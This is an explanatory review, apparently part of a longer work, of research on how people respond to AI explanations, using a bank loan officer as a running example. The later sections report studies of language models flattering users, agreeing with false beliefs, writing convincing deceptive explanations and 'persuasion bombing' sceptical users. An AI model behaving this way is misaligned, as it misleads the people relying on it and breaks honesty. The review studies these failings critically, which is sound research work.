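The follow-up also tested a form of explanation, a mark on some X-rays that showed where the problem was. Physicians who were not radiologists were 5.7% more accurate with the marks, while the radiologists' smaller gain could have been due to chance. Like the highlighted routes in the maze experiment, a mark lets people check the advice instead of trusting its source. But because the advice was never wrong, the study can't show whether marks help people reject wrong advice.

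### Numbers as a sign of intelligence

People can also give an explanation authority because it looks technical. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, studied this with 96 students on an AI course and 53 online workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots ran the same algorithm and made identical moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. They differed only in how they explained themselves:

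- The first gave a reason for each move in lively everyday language.
- The second only announced the move, as in "I will move right".
- The third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring.

Participants ranked the robots on five measures: how understandable the explanations were, how much confidence participants had in the robot's ability, how intelligent and how friendly it seemed, and how willing they were to give it a second chance after it failed. The AI students ranked the robot that gave reasons highest on all five. Friendliness was the only measure on which the online workers ranked it clearly above the robot that announced its moves. The table shows which of the other two robots each group ranked higher.

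| | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Announcements | Announcements |
| Confidence | No clear difference | Announcements |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear difference |
| Friendliness | Announcements | Announcements |
| Second chance | No clear difference | Announcements |

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet thought the robot that displayed them was more intelligent. Their written comments suggest this was because they took numbers as a sign that the robot was following a formula. Many also expected to use the numbers to find faults, even if they couldn't yet say what the numbers meant. Some of the online workers were impressed for nearly the opposite reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

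Ehsan and colleagues call this faith in numbers unwarranted, which is only partly fair to the students. The Q-values did determine the robot's moves, and a few students worked out that it always chose the highest one. The reasons in everyday language came from a separate model that the researchers had built to produce plausible, human-like rationales. The numbers were therefore the more faithful explanation, although the robot with the rationales won. The students were wrong to think that the robot with the numbers was cleverer, and they expected too much from the numbers. A Q-value shows how highly the algorithm rates a move but not how it arrived at that rating.

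The study suggests that technical training may not protect people from being impressed by numbers, and may give them another reason to be impressed. However, it recorded rankings rather than decisions, and students differ from online workers in more than their knowledge of AI.

The loan officer's figure of 6.02 percentage points also calls for caution, because the decimals reflect how the software formats its output, not how accurate the figure is. If a second run of the explanation tool on the same application gave 4.8, the ".02" would mean nothing. The figure would deserve more trust if repeated runs agreed closely and someone had tested the tool against the model. Quoting the figure to an applicant also gives the officer some of its authority, much as some recruiters have used AI scores to win arguments.

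### Vouching for the system

Most people board a plane without knowing how it works, because they trust the institutions that govern flying. *Social Explainability of AI*, by Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, proposes explaining AI in a similar way. A social explanation covers who built, tested and regulates a system, or how it protects people's data, instead of how it reaches its outputs. This could help people who would learn nothing from a list of weights.

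The researchers first asked 24 people what they wanted to know about AI systems. Their answers included how well the systems work, what data the systems collect, and who controls and regulates them. In the main study, 350 people in the UK saw online ads with an explanation of why an AI had chosen those ads, then rated their trust in the system from 0 to 5.

The technical explanations listed percentages, such as 30% for relevance to the person's offline activity and 20% for relevance to their search history. Some social explanations stated that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had certified the AI. Others included a promise not to pass on the person's data. Combined explanations added a sentence about the particular advertisement, such as "you have searched for carpentry tools earlier".

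Trust in technical explanations varied with how people rated their own digital skills, from highest among those who said "excellent" to lowest among those who said "satisfactory". Trust in social explanations varied much less with skill. People trusted explanations that combined the two more than purely social ones, including when the social part was certification.

These differences were small, and average trust was only 2.32. Only about 60 participants, roughly 18%, were in the group with the lowest skills. People also have little to lose from a badly chosen advertisement, so the study is a reasonable first test but can't show that social explanations would satisfy someone who has been refused a loan.

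A more basic objection is that approval of a system does not explain any single decision. The bank could tell every applicant, including those it accepted, that a regulator had approved its model, so the approval can't be why it refused a particular applicant. Even a very good model makes some mistakes, and an applicant needs information about her own case to spot one. The study gives this objection some support, since the sentence that raised trust in the combined explanations was the one about why the person was seeing that advertisement.

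The comparison with flying has a similar weakness. Passengers on a plane all want the same outcome, while a lending model's decisions differ from one applicant to the next. Everyone also hears about a plane crash, but nobody finds out when a model wrongly refuses someone who would have repaid. Institutions that oversee lending therefore have less to learn from than those that oversee aviation, unless they look for such mistakes.

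Social explanations are better suited to the question of whether to rely on a system at all. An applicant can't test the bank's model, so she can reasonably give weight to approval from a body that tested it on people like her and could have rejected it. But approval is often weaker evidence than that. In their follow-up study, Gaube and colleagues noted that more than 190 AI products for radiology carried the European CE mark, which a product needs before it can go on sale. Few studies had examined how such products affected diagnoses or patients in real clinics, and the results were inconclusive.

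Kroeger and colleagues warn that a trusted system is not necessarily trustworthy, and that explanations can lead people to trust a system they would not trust if they fully understood it. A sentence about certification is especially easy to misuse in this way, because it takes no effort to write and most applicants would never check it.

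## Scarcity, secrecy and the avoidance of explanations

People may also value an explanation more when it is harder to get. Suppose the bank lets only senior staff open the explanation tool, so the loan officer has to ask one of them why the model refused an applicant. She may give more weight to the two reasons she hears than she would if they appeared on her own screen. This would be an example of the scarcity heuristic, the tendency to value something more because it is rare, restricted or about to become unavailable.

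Yet people also turn down free explanations that are one click away. The evidence for this is more direct than the evidence on scarcity, because it comes from an experiment with AI explanations rather than from studies of cookies and government documents.

### Commodity theory and the cookie jar

In 1968 the psychologist Brock proposed commodity theory, which holds that "any commodity will be valued to the extent that it is unavailable". The theory covers information as well as goods. It predicts that a message is more persuasive if few people have access to it and if it takes effort to obtain.

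Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, tested the theory with cookies. They analysed ratings from 134 female students, who each tasted a cookie from a glass jar that held two or ten. For some students, a second experimenter came in before the tasting and swapped the jar for one with more or fewer cookies. He said either that he had taken the wrong jar by accident, or that his own participants had eaten more (or fewer) cookies than he expected.

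The students then rated how much they wanted to eat more of the cookies. The table gives average ratings on a nine-point scale, reversed here so that a higher number means a stronger desire for more.

| | Two cookies in the jar | Ten cookies in the jar |
|---|---|---|
| Number never changed | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Number changed by accident | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Number changed because of demand | 7.4 | 3.0 |

Students wanted the cookies more when there were only two, and more still when they had seen the number fall. They wanted them most when it fell because other people had eaten them. That last result mixes scarcity with social proof, since the students could infer that the cookies were good. When the number rose to ten, the reason for the increase made no significant difference.

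The students did not think the scarce cookies tasted better. If explanations work the same way, an officer might be more eager to get a restricted explanation but find it no more convincing after reading it.

The effect may also be weaker for explanations than for cookies. Earlier tests of commodity theory mostly restricted access to messages, and did not confirm its predictions. Worchel and colleagues suggest that restricting access has less effect because it doesn't imply that the supply is running out. An explanation is like a message in this respect, because a senior colleague can read it without leaving any less for the officer.

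People may also react against scarcity when they notice that someone is using it to influence them. In a follow-up with 66 students, 13 worked out what the researchers were testing, and their ratings tended in the opposite direction to the scarcity effect. Thirteen people are too few to establish that such a reaction exists, but the scarcity effect appeared only when the researchers excluded these students.

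### The secrecy heuristic

Secret documents resemble AI explanations more than cookies do. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, proposed that people treat secrecy as a sign of quality, and reported three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

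In the second, people read two real government papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, that took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers described one paper, chosen at random, as previously classified and the other as always public. Schneier on Security's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes the researchers as saying that most people thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned. The effect was modest, with an average quality rating of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public on a scale from 1 to 11, as Richey (2013) reports in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*.

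The third experiment used a single National Security Council document, which people again rated higher when they thought it was secret. They also judged other people's decisions more favourably when those decisions were based on secret information. By analogy, a manager who says a refusal is based on confidential risk data might meet less resistance than one who gives the same data without calling it confidential.

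The researchers wrote in The New York Times that people "inflate" the value of secret information. Dick Heuer, a reader of Richey's article, objected that the claim needs more evidence. People are right to trust secret reports more if those reports are more accurate on average, which the experiments did not test.

The objection works better for accuracy than for reasoning. Someone who can't check a paper's facts can sensibly use the label as a clue, but she has the whole argument in front of her and shouldn't need a label to judge it. How useful the label is also depends on why the information is secret. A government may classify a report because it draws on a well-placed source. A bank usually keeps its model confidential to stop competitors copying it and applicants gaming it, and neither purpose makes the model's explanations more accurate.

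### Restricted dashboards, confidential models and deadlines

No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same AI explanation when it is labelled restricted and when it is labelled open. Research on scarcity and secrecy can therefore only suggest how these labels might affect people's responses.

The cookie results suggest that if the bank took the explanation tool away from ordinary loan officers, they would want it more than officers who had never had it. The secrecy results suggest that an officer would rate the reasons on a printout slightly higher if it were marked "restricted".

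Travers and colleagues studied secret information that people got to read, so their results apply better to a leak than to a software supplier's refusal to tell the bank how its model weighs the inputs. Suppose the officer lowers her voice and says, "I'm not supposed to tell you this, but the system marks people down for short job tenure." The applicant might believe this more readily than the same reason in the bank's official letter, though both came from the same tool. If the bank refused to give any reason, the applicant might suspect that it had something to hide.

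Deadlines can make either the explanation or the time to read it scarce. If applicants can ask for the reasons only within 30 days of a refusal, the explanation will soon be unavailable, and commodity theory predicts that they will want it more. If an officer has four minutes per file, the explanation stays available but she has little time to think about it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) cites work by Shahu and colleagues in which time pressure made people comply more with an AI's suggestions, regardless of how good the explanations were. That result is about scarce time, so it doesn't show that people value scarce explanations more. An offer that expires in ten minutes could make people want the explanation more while leaving them too little time to check it.

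### Declining a free explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) offered people explanations and recorded whether they took them. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and considered two real, unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could either follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower or treat the two equally. Their decisions could affect real $10,000 loans, because the lender would act on a randomly selected participant's answer.

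Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Before deciding, many could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. Some explanations used SHAP values to show which factors had raised the high-risk borrower's score, and these factors could include the borrower's race and gender.

About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see the scores but less eager to see the explanations. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, says the two groups differed by 8.8 percentage points in how often they avoided explanations. The difference was about 10 points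 when the offer presented the explanation as a check on fairness.

Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, which means avoiding information that would make it harder to do what one wants with a clear conscience. A participant whose bonus depends on repayment earns more, on average, by following the AI. If she reads that the AI marked a borrower down for being a woman, she has to choose between her bonus and treating the borrower fairly. If she sees only the score, she can follow it and tell herself that she was just being careful with the lender's money.

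The explanations changed some people's decisions, so people had a reason to avoid them. Participants who learned that race and gender had raised the risk estimate were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Altiorem gives this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Roughly three-quarters therefore still followed the AI after learning that it had used race and gender.

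Someone paid on repayment might skip the explanation for a more innocent reason: she already has what she needs from the risk score. To test this, Chan ran a version that hid race and gender and instead showed whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even, as set out in the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025). If the score were enough, those paid on repayment should have skipped explanations here too, but the difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared. The difference also shrank when Chan kept race and gender but presented the explanations as purely financial.

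This is good evidence that the prospect of learning about discrimination mattered, but it is less clear whose behaviour it changed. The difference could have shrunk because people whose pay depended on repayment stopped avoiding the explanations, or because people on fixed pay lost interest once there was no discrimination to find. The second possibility would mean that the repayment bonus had made people care less about fairness, which is a little different from making them avoid the facts.

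Wilful ignorance also accounts for only a small share of the unread explanations. More than half of the participants declined them, and the repayment bonus accounted for about nine percentage points of that. Many of the rest probably weren't curious or just wanted to finish the online survey. Loan officers have more at stake than a dollar, since they could lose their jobs or break discrimination law, and this could make them either more careful to read explanations or more anxious to avoid them.

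### Blame for not looking

In an interview for the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *D^3 Associates Spotlight Series*, Chan suggests that people may prefer a black box because it protects them from scrutiny or responsibility. For example, an officer who never opened the explanation can say she didn't know.

Another part of the study tested how well that excuse works. Participants could cut the bonus of someone who, for the sake of repayment, had followed the AI's biased recommendation. Under the registered plan, they could take away up to $10 and would pay one cent for each dollar. They judged three kinds of people: those who knew that the AI had used race and gender, those who didn't know, and those who could have found out but chose not to.

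Altiorem reports that the penalties came to 13.3% of earnings and were 51.0% higher for people who had chosen not to know, but it doesn't identify the comparison group. If that group had no chance to find out, participants blamed avoidable ignorance more than unavoidable ignorance, which is unsurprising. If it knew and went ahead anyway, participants thought choosing not to know was worse than openly accepting the bias, which would be a much stronger finding.

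On either reading, choosing not to look protects the officer only until someone learns she had the choice. If the bank's software records that it offered her an explanation and she closed the window, the record could count against her.

### Knowing something the model doesn't

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict with fairness. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and could earn a bonus for being right. An AI had labelled the borrower high risk, and participants stated how much they would pay for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. They bought it only if a randomly drawn price was no higher than their offer. Their best strategy was to offer exactly what the explanation was worth to them, because the offer determined whether they bought it but not the price.

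The borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants first made an offer without knowing the reason for the gap. They then read a private note saying that the borrower had spent those years on an accredited training programme, and made a second offer. The AI did not have this information. Chan (2025) explains in *Value of AI Explanations*, the plan for this experiment, that the AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job.

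The note should have made the explanation more valuable. In an invented example, borrowers with this label have a 40% chance of repaying, whichever feature led to the label. A participant who hasn't read the note should predict default, and will be right 60% of the time. The explanation doesn't help her, because she would predict default whichever feature it named.

Now she reads about the training programme. If the employment gap caused the label, the AI relied on the wrong thing and the borrower's chance of repaying is really 80%. If something else caused it, such as heavy debts, the chance is still 40%. Suppose these two cases are equally likely. Without the explanation, the average chance of repayment is 60%, so she should predict repayment and will be right 60% of the time. With the explanation, she can predict repayment in the first case, where she will be right 80% of the time, and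 default in the second, where she will be right 60% of the time. Her average rises to 70%.

| Share of correct predictions | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 60% | 60% |
| With the note | 60% | 70% |

The note and the explanation improve her accuracy only when she has both. If a correct prediction earned her $1, the explanation would be worth nothing to her before she read the note and 10 cents afterwards.

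After reading the note, participants instead offered 25.6% less for the explanation. Chan attributes this to a failure of contingent reasoning, the process of thinking through what one would do in each of several possible situations. To see the explanation's value, participants had to imagine that it named the employment gap, work out what they would then predict, and do the same for some other feature. People who skip that step can easily feel that the note has already dealt with the suspicious part of the file and that less is left to explain.

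Other participants got a short tutorial on the two cases, and their offers rose by 23.7% after the note. This suggests that people could follow the reasoning but didn't think of it for themselves, much as most of Lombrozo's students could multiply probabilities but didn't do so when choosing an explanation.

The note always came second, so offers may have fallen partly because people had lost interest by their second offer. That can't explain why offers rose among people who had the tutorial, since they also made two. But the tutorial may have worked partly as a hint, because people who have just read a lesson on when an explanation is useful may guess that the researcher expects them to pay more for one.

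A loan officer who knows that the closure of the town's largest employer explains many short job tenures could easily make the same mistake. She needs the tool more than a colleague who doesn't know about the closure, but she might feel that she already understands the applicant's situation and can do without it. If the tool lists short job tenure as a reason for the refusal, she has grounds to question the decision, but if it lists only card balances, her knowledge of the town doesn't help the applicant much.

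The officer would be adding a fact that the model never had, whereas the participants in Bauer and colleagues' lending experiment overruled the AI because of a trait it had already taken into account.

### Usefulness, feeling and understanding

Chan's two experiments found different reasons for passing up an explanation. Beretta and Rinzivillo offer a way to organise such reasons, using a framework that Sharot and Sunstein published in 2020. In this framework, people estimate three things before they seek information: whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. Each estimate can make them want the information, want to avoid it or feel indifferent to it.

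In these terms, the first experiment was mainly about feeling, because participants whose pay depended on repayment expected to be uncomfortable if they learned how the AI had reached its score. The second was about usefulness, which participants misjudged. Understanding matters when people think they already know what an explanation will tell them. For example, an officer who has seen "short job tenure" on 20 refusals may not open the next explanation, although it could contain something new.

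Beretta and Rinzivillo add that biases can distort each estimate. Automation bias makes an explanation seem less useful, because people see little point in checking a system that is usually right. Unrealistic optimism makes them less inclined to look for risks. Confirmation bias leads them to skip the caveats.

Their position paper has no new data, and the framework is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour after the fact. For example, an officer who leaves an explanation unopened may see no use for it, dread what it contains or think she already knows it. Chan's experiments are more informative because they changed one thing at a time. Hiding race and gender removed the unpleasant discovery, while the tutorial made the explanation's usefulness easier to see. A bank would need to know why its officers avoid explanations, because a tutorial would do little for an officer whose bonus gives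 her a reason not to look.

People can also seek too many explanations. Beretta and Rinzivillo describe someone who keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome. She believes that understanding the prediction will let her change the outcome, but it depends on things beyond her control. A refused applicant who keeps asking the bank for more detail might be making the same mistake, or she might be looking for an error in her file, in which case the extra detail could be useful.

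Excess is a more obvious problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Beretta and Rinzivillo imagine one that drafts a document or plans a project and explains each choice, the alternatives it considered and the assumptions it made. Its user has so much to read that she can't finish the task. She could sensibly skip most of the explanations if she could tell which few she needed to read.

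## Explanations written by language models

Suppose the bank replaces the two-item list on the loan officer's screen with a chatbot built on a language model, a system trained to produce text, like the one behind ChatGPT. The officer types "Why did we refuse this applicant?" and gets a clear paragraph about short job tenure and card debt. She can ask for a gentler version for an upset customer. If she types that she doesn't believe the explanation, the chatbot replies to that too.

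A language model can adapt its explanation to each reader and respond to objections, whereas a list of weights is the same for everyone. The weights also come from a calculation on the decision model's inputs. A language model can write equally fluent reasons for accepting an applicant and for refusing her, so fluency is no evidence that an explanation gives the real reason for a decision.

### Two jobs for a language model

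The chatbot may be putting another system's output into words. In the loan example, the explanation tool supplies a table of weights, and the language model turns it into a paragraph. If the tool has wrongly named job tenure when the postcode was responsible, the paragraph repeats the mistake in more readable prose. The language model can also add mistakes, such as writing that the applicant's income counted against her when it slightly helped. The bank can catch these added mistakes by comparing the paragraph with the table, but that comparison won't reveal errors in the table itself.

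In other cases the language model makes the judgement itself, for example when the bank has it read an applicant's covering letter and recommend a decision. There is then no table to compare its explanation with. When the officer asks for the reason, the model generates it like any other text, without looking up a record of how it reached its answer. Reasoning that the model writes out before answering is more likely to be faithful, because the model can use it to produce the answer. But factors that the reasoning never mentions may also have affected the answer.

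In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 60 short news items as left-wing, centrist or right-wing twice, asking first for a one-sentence explanation and then for three bullet points. Eight items got a different label the second time, and the new explanations supported the new labels. The researchers suggest that the longer reasoning may have led the model to a different classification, in which case asking for a fuller explanation changed the decision it was supposed to explain. Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the changes, but that would be no more reassuring. When asking for bullet points, the researchers also suggested mentioning the publication's usual political bias, which the model could only guess because they had withheld the publication's name.

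### Models that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with a user's stated or implied views, often at the expense of accuracy. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

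Users are often right, so some agreement with them is deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test that records whether each user's claim is valid and counts only agreement with claims that needed correcting. This distinction matters when interpreting overall rates of sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but a change from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

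A stricter method is to use only questions that the model reliably answers correctly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept questions that a model answered correctly even after the researchers swapped the order of the options, then counted how many answers flipped when the user stated a wrong opinion. In all three models tested, more answers flipped when the user persisted in that opinion over several rounds.

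The best measurements for the newest models come from *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), which covers 106 models released over about four years. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so a model's own preference for one cancelled out. The table gives the average for all models.

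| What the user writes | Model answers "yes" |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | about 72% |

Newer models are less likely to agree when a user adds "right?". The phrase raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude models changed in the same direction. However, "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, including those whose agreement fell most with "right?", so a developer who tested only "right?" could miss the remaining sycophancy. Parikh concludes that the newer models are responding to a particular construction, and not to the user's wish for agreement.

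In Parikh's experiment, agreeing with someone about a cat's name did no harm, and the one-word answers were unlike most conversations. But a loan officer could easily type, "I'm sure it was her job tenure. Is that why we refused her?" If the model behaves as it did in the experiment, the officer is more likely to get a yes, followed by a paragraph supporting it. A colleague who suspects the card balances could get an equally good paragraph about those. People with confirmation bias usually search for evidence that fits what they already believe, but here the chatbot writes it for them.

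### What the stated reasons leave out

Sycophancy experiments resemble the faithfulness tests that delete an input and check the output, but the input they change is the user's opinion. If adding the words "I've settled on Luna" changes a model's answer from no to yes, those words helped cause the answer. If the model then said it recommended Luna because the name is short and easy to call across a garden, its explanation would be sensible but unfaithful.

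Batista and Griffiths report that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a simple statement from the user, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Wang, Li and colleagues traced this to late stages of the models' processing, where the user's opinion overrode facts the models had learned. An explanation that listed only facts in favour of X would leave out the main reason for the answer, which was the user's opinion.

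These experiments recorded only the models' answers, not their explanations, so they can't show how often an explanation would have mentioned the user's influence. Parikh, for example, allowed only a yes or a no. The experiments do show that a current model's answer can depend on something irrelevant to the merits. The officer can't rule this out by reading the explanation, but she can ask again in a new conversation without giving her own view.

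### The effect of agreement on the user

Batista and Griffiths tested how an agreeable chatbot affects people's beliefs. In their game, 557 participants tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, which was that all three must be even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, then made three guesses at the rule and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100. Between guesses, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another example. Most of the chatbots had instructions about which examples to choose.

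| Examples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Ones that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Ones that matched the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without instructions had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, and very few found the rule. The researchers told another chatbot to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, and its users did no worse, with 11.8% finding the rule. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the flattery.

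Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly well but doesn't know how the chatbot chose its example. Suppose a participant is deciding between "even numbers that rise by two" and "any even numbers". With even numbers up to 20, 8 sequences fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would have a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. Seeing it should therefore multiply the odds on the narrow rule by 125. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fitted the participant's guess, the sequence would have appeared whichever rule was true, so seeing it shouldn't change the odds.

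The loan officer would be in the same position if she asked for examples to check her theory about job tenure and got five refused applicants who had all just changed jobs. But the game was abstract and took about five minutes. A real officer has other sources of information, including applicants who tell her the theory is wrong.

People seem to like it when a chatbot agrees with them on more personal matters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers 9% higher. Its answers mentioned the other person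 in the conflict less often, which may partly explain these results.

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. According to Stanford University (2026), models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did on general requests for advice and forum posts.

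Good news has a similar appeal. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about their future investing, some of them supposedly from an AI. Those who got favourable predictions rated them more valid, reliable and personal than those who got unfavourable ones did. An applicant might find a refusal letter more accurate if the language model writing it had been told to begin with her strengths.

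These studies concern advice, predictions and a number game, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations of AI decisions.

### Convincing reasons for false verdicts

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason that GPT-3 had generated by completing the phrase "This is true because" or "This is false because".

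A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Unlike placebic explanations, which have no content, these reasons had plenty, and that content made people's beliefs less accurate.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that ratings had more room to move away from the truth than towards it, if most people started on the right side of the scale. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4, for example, can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. The comparison with bare verdicts doesn't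 have this problem, because it compares explained wrong verdicts with unexplained ones.

Neither trust in AI nor a higher score on a test of reflective thinking protected people from the added effect of the explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more easily misled about false headlines. However, they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel well informed.

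Explanations with bad logic misled people somewhat less. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the reason given, even if true, would not have established the verdict. The loan officer could likewise check whether "short job tenure", if true, would be enough to justify the decision.

Checking the facts is harder, as an example in the earlier preprint shows. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) also tested trivia, and it labels as "honest" a false explanation that a plane's black box is painted matte black. The explanation it labels "deceptive" correctly says that the box is painted bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash.

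GPT-3 is now very old, and the researchers selected its better explanations. Current models write more convincingly and make fewer factual mistakes, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often people will encounter false explanations, but a better guide to how those explanations affect them.

### Explanations where there is no agreed answer

In the second part of their study, Wang and colleagues tested judgements of news bias, which are harder to verify than a fact such as the colour of a black box. They asked 124 people to each label three news items as left, centre or right and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then saw GPT-4o's label with either the one-sentence explanation or the three bullet points, and answered again. For comparison, the researchers used the political leaning that the website AllSides gives each publisher. This is a convention rather than a correct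 answer for each item, since a left-wing newspaper can print a neutral article.

| | AI's label matched the publisher's | AI's label differed from the publisher's |
|---|---|---|
| Participants matched the publisher's label before seeing the AI's | 68% | 26% |
| Participants matched it afterwards | 76% | 18% |
| Average rise in confidence | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Participants gained as much confidence when the AI's label differed from the publisher's as when it matched. In both cases, they moved their own labels towards the AI's. These shifts cancelled out, so participants matched the publisher's label 47% of the time both before and after the AI's input.

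The experiment does not establish that the explanations made people overconfident, because everyone saw an AI label with an explanation. Nobody answered twice without help, so some of the added confidence may have come from rereading the item. The AI had also agreed with participants' first answers 61% of the time, and agreement can be a good reason for confidence.

The evidence that longer explanations change minds is stronger. Participants changed 19.9% of their answers after seeing bullet points and 7.5% after seeing one sentence. Among those who had disagreed with the AI, 42% adopted its label after the bullet points, compared with 15% after the single sentence. The difference remained when the researchers left out the eight items with inconsistent labels, but the size of the difference is uncertain because only 51 answers changed in total.

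Participants' political leaning predicted neither their first labels nor how well their final labels matched the publishers'. Politics may still affect how people receive explanations. The tests did not measure whether Republicans were more convinced by explanations that described an article as biased to the left, and only 21 participants were Republicans.

### When the model argues back

An officer who doubts an explanation will naturally question the chatbot. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who questioned GPT-4 in this way. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in the model's replies.

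When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model usually produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it added apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but kept the recommendation. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to a sense of partnership, using "we" to describe work on the problem. The researchers call this persuasion bombing. One reply told a consultant "You are correct in your assessment", which sounds like a concession. Another apologised for the confusion and then blamed the user for not providing any financial data.

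Downes objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case a good business student would defend a recommendation too. The second objection matters because persistence is a fault only when the model is wrong. Walsh does not report how many consultants changed their minds. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports a sample of 244 consultants, but some of them may never have tried to check the model's answers.

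The finding also seems to contradict research on sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently gave up an answer when the user pushed back, then compounded the error in later turns. The difference may lie in what the user asks for. In many sycophancy tests, the user proposes another answer and the model adopts it. The consultants often asked for clarification or justification, and a model that tries to satisfy that request will justify its answer further. If that is right, an officer who types "Are you sure? Explain again" will get a longer defence of job tenure, and one who types "I think it was the card balances" may get agreement, but in neither case will the model have rechecked the file.

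### When generated text helps

Because language models can argue back, they can also correct people. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants in which conversations with a language model made people less confident in conspiracy theories and other false beliefs. This happened whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a person, which suggests that the arguments, rather than the AI's authority, persuaded them. Temple Law's *bots facts and persuasion* (2025) lists a 2024 paper in *Science* that found a lasting reduction in conspiracy beliefs after such conversations.

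A static list could not have answered each believer's own evidence. But the researchers already knew which beliefs they wanted to correct. A bank that uses a chatbot to defend its refusals doesn't know which of them are mistaken, so the chatbot would defend the mistaken ones too.

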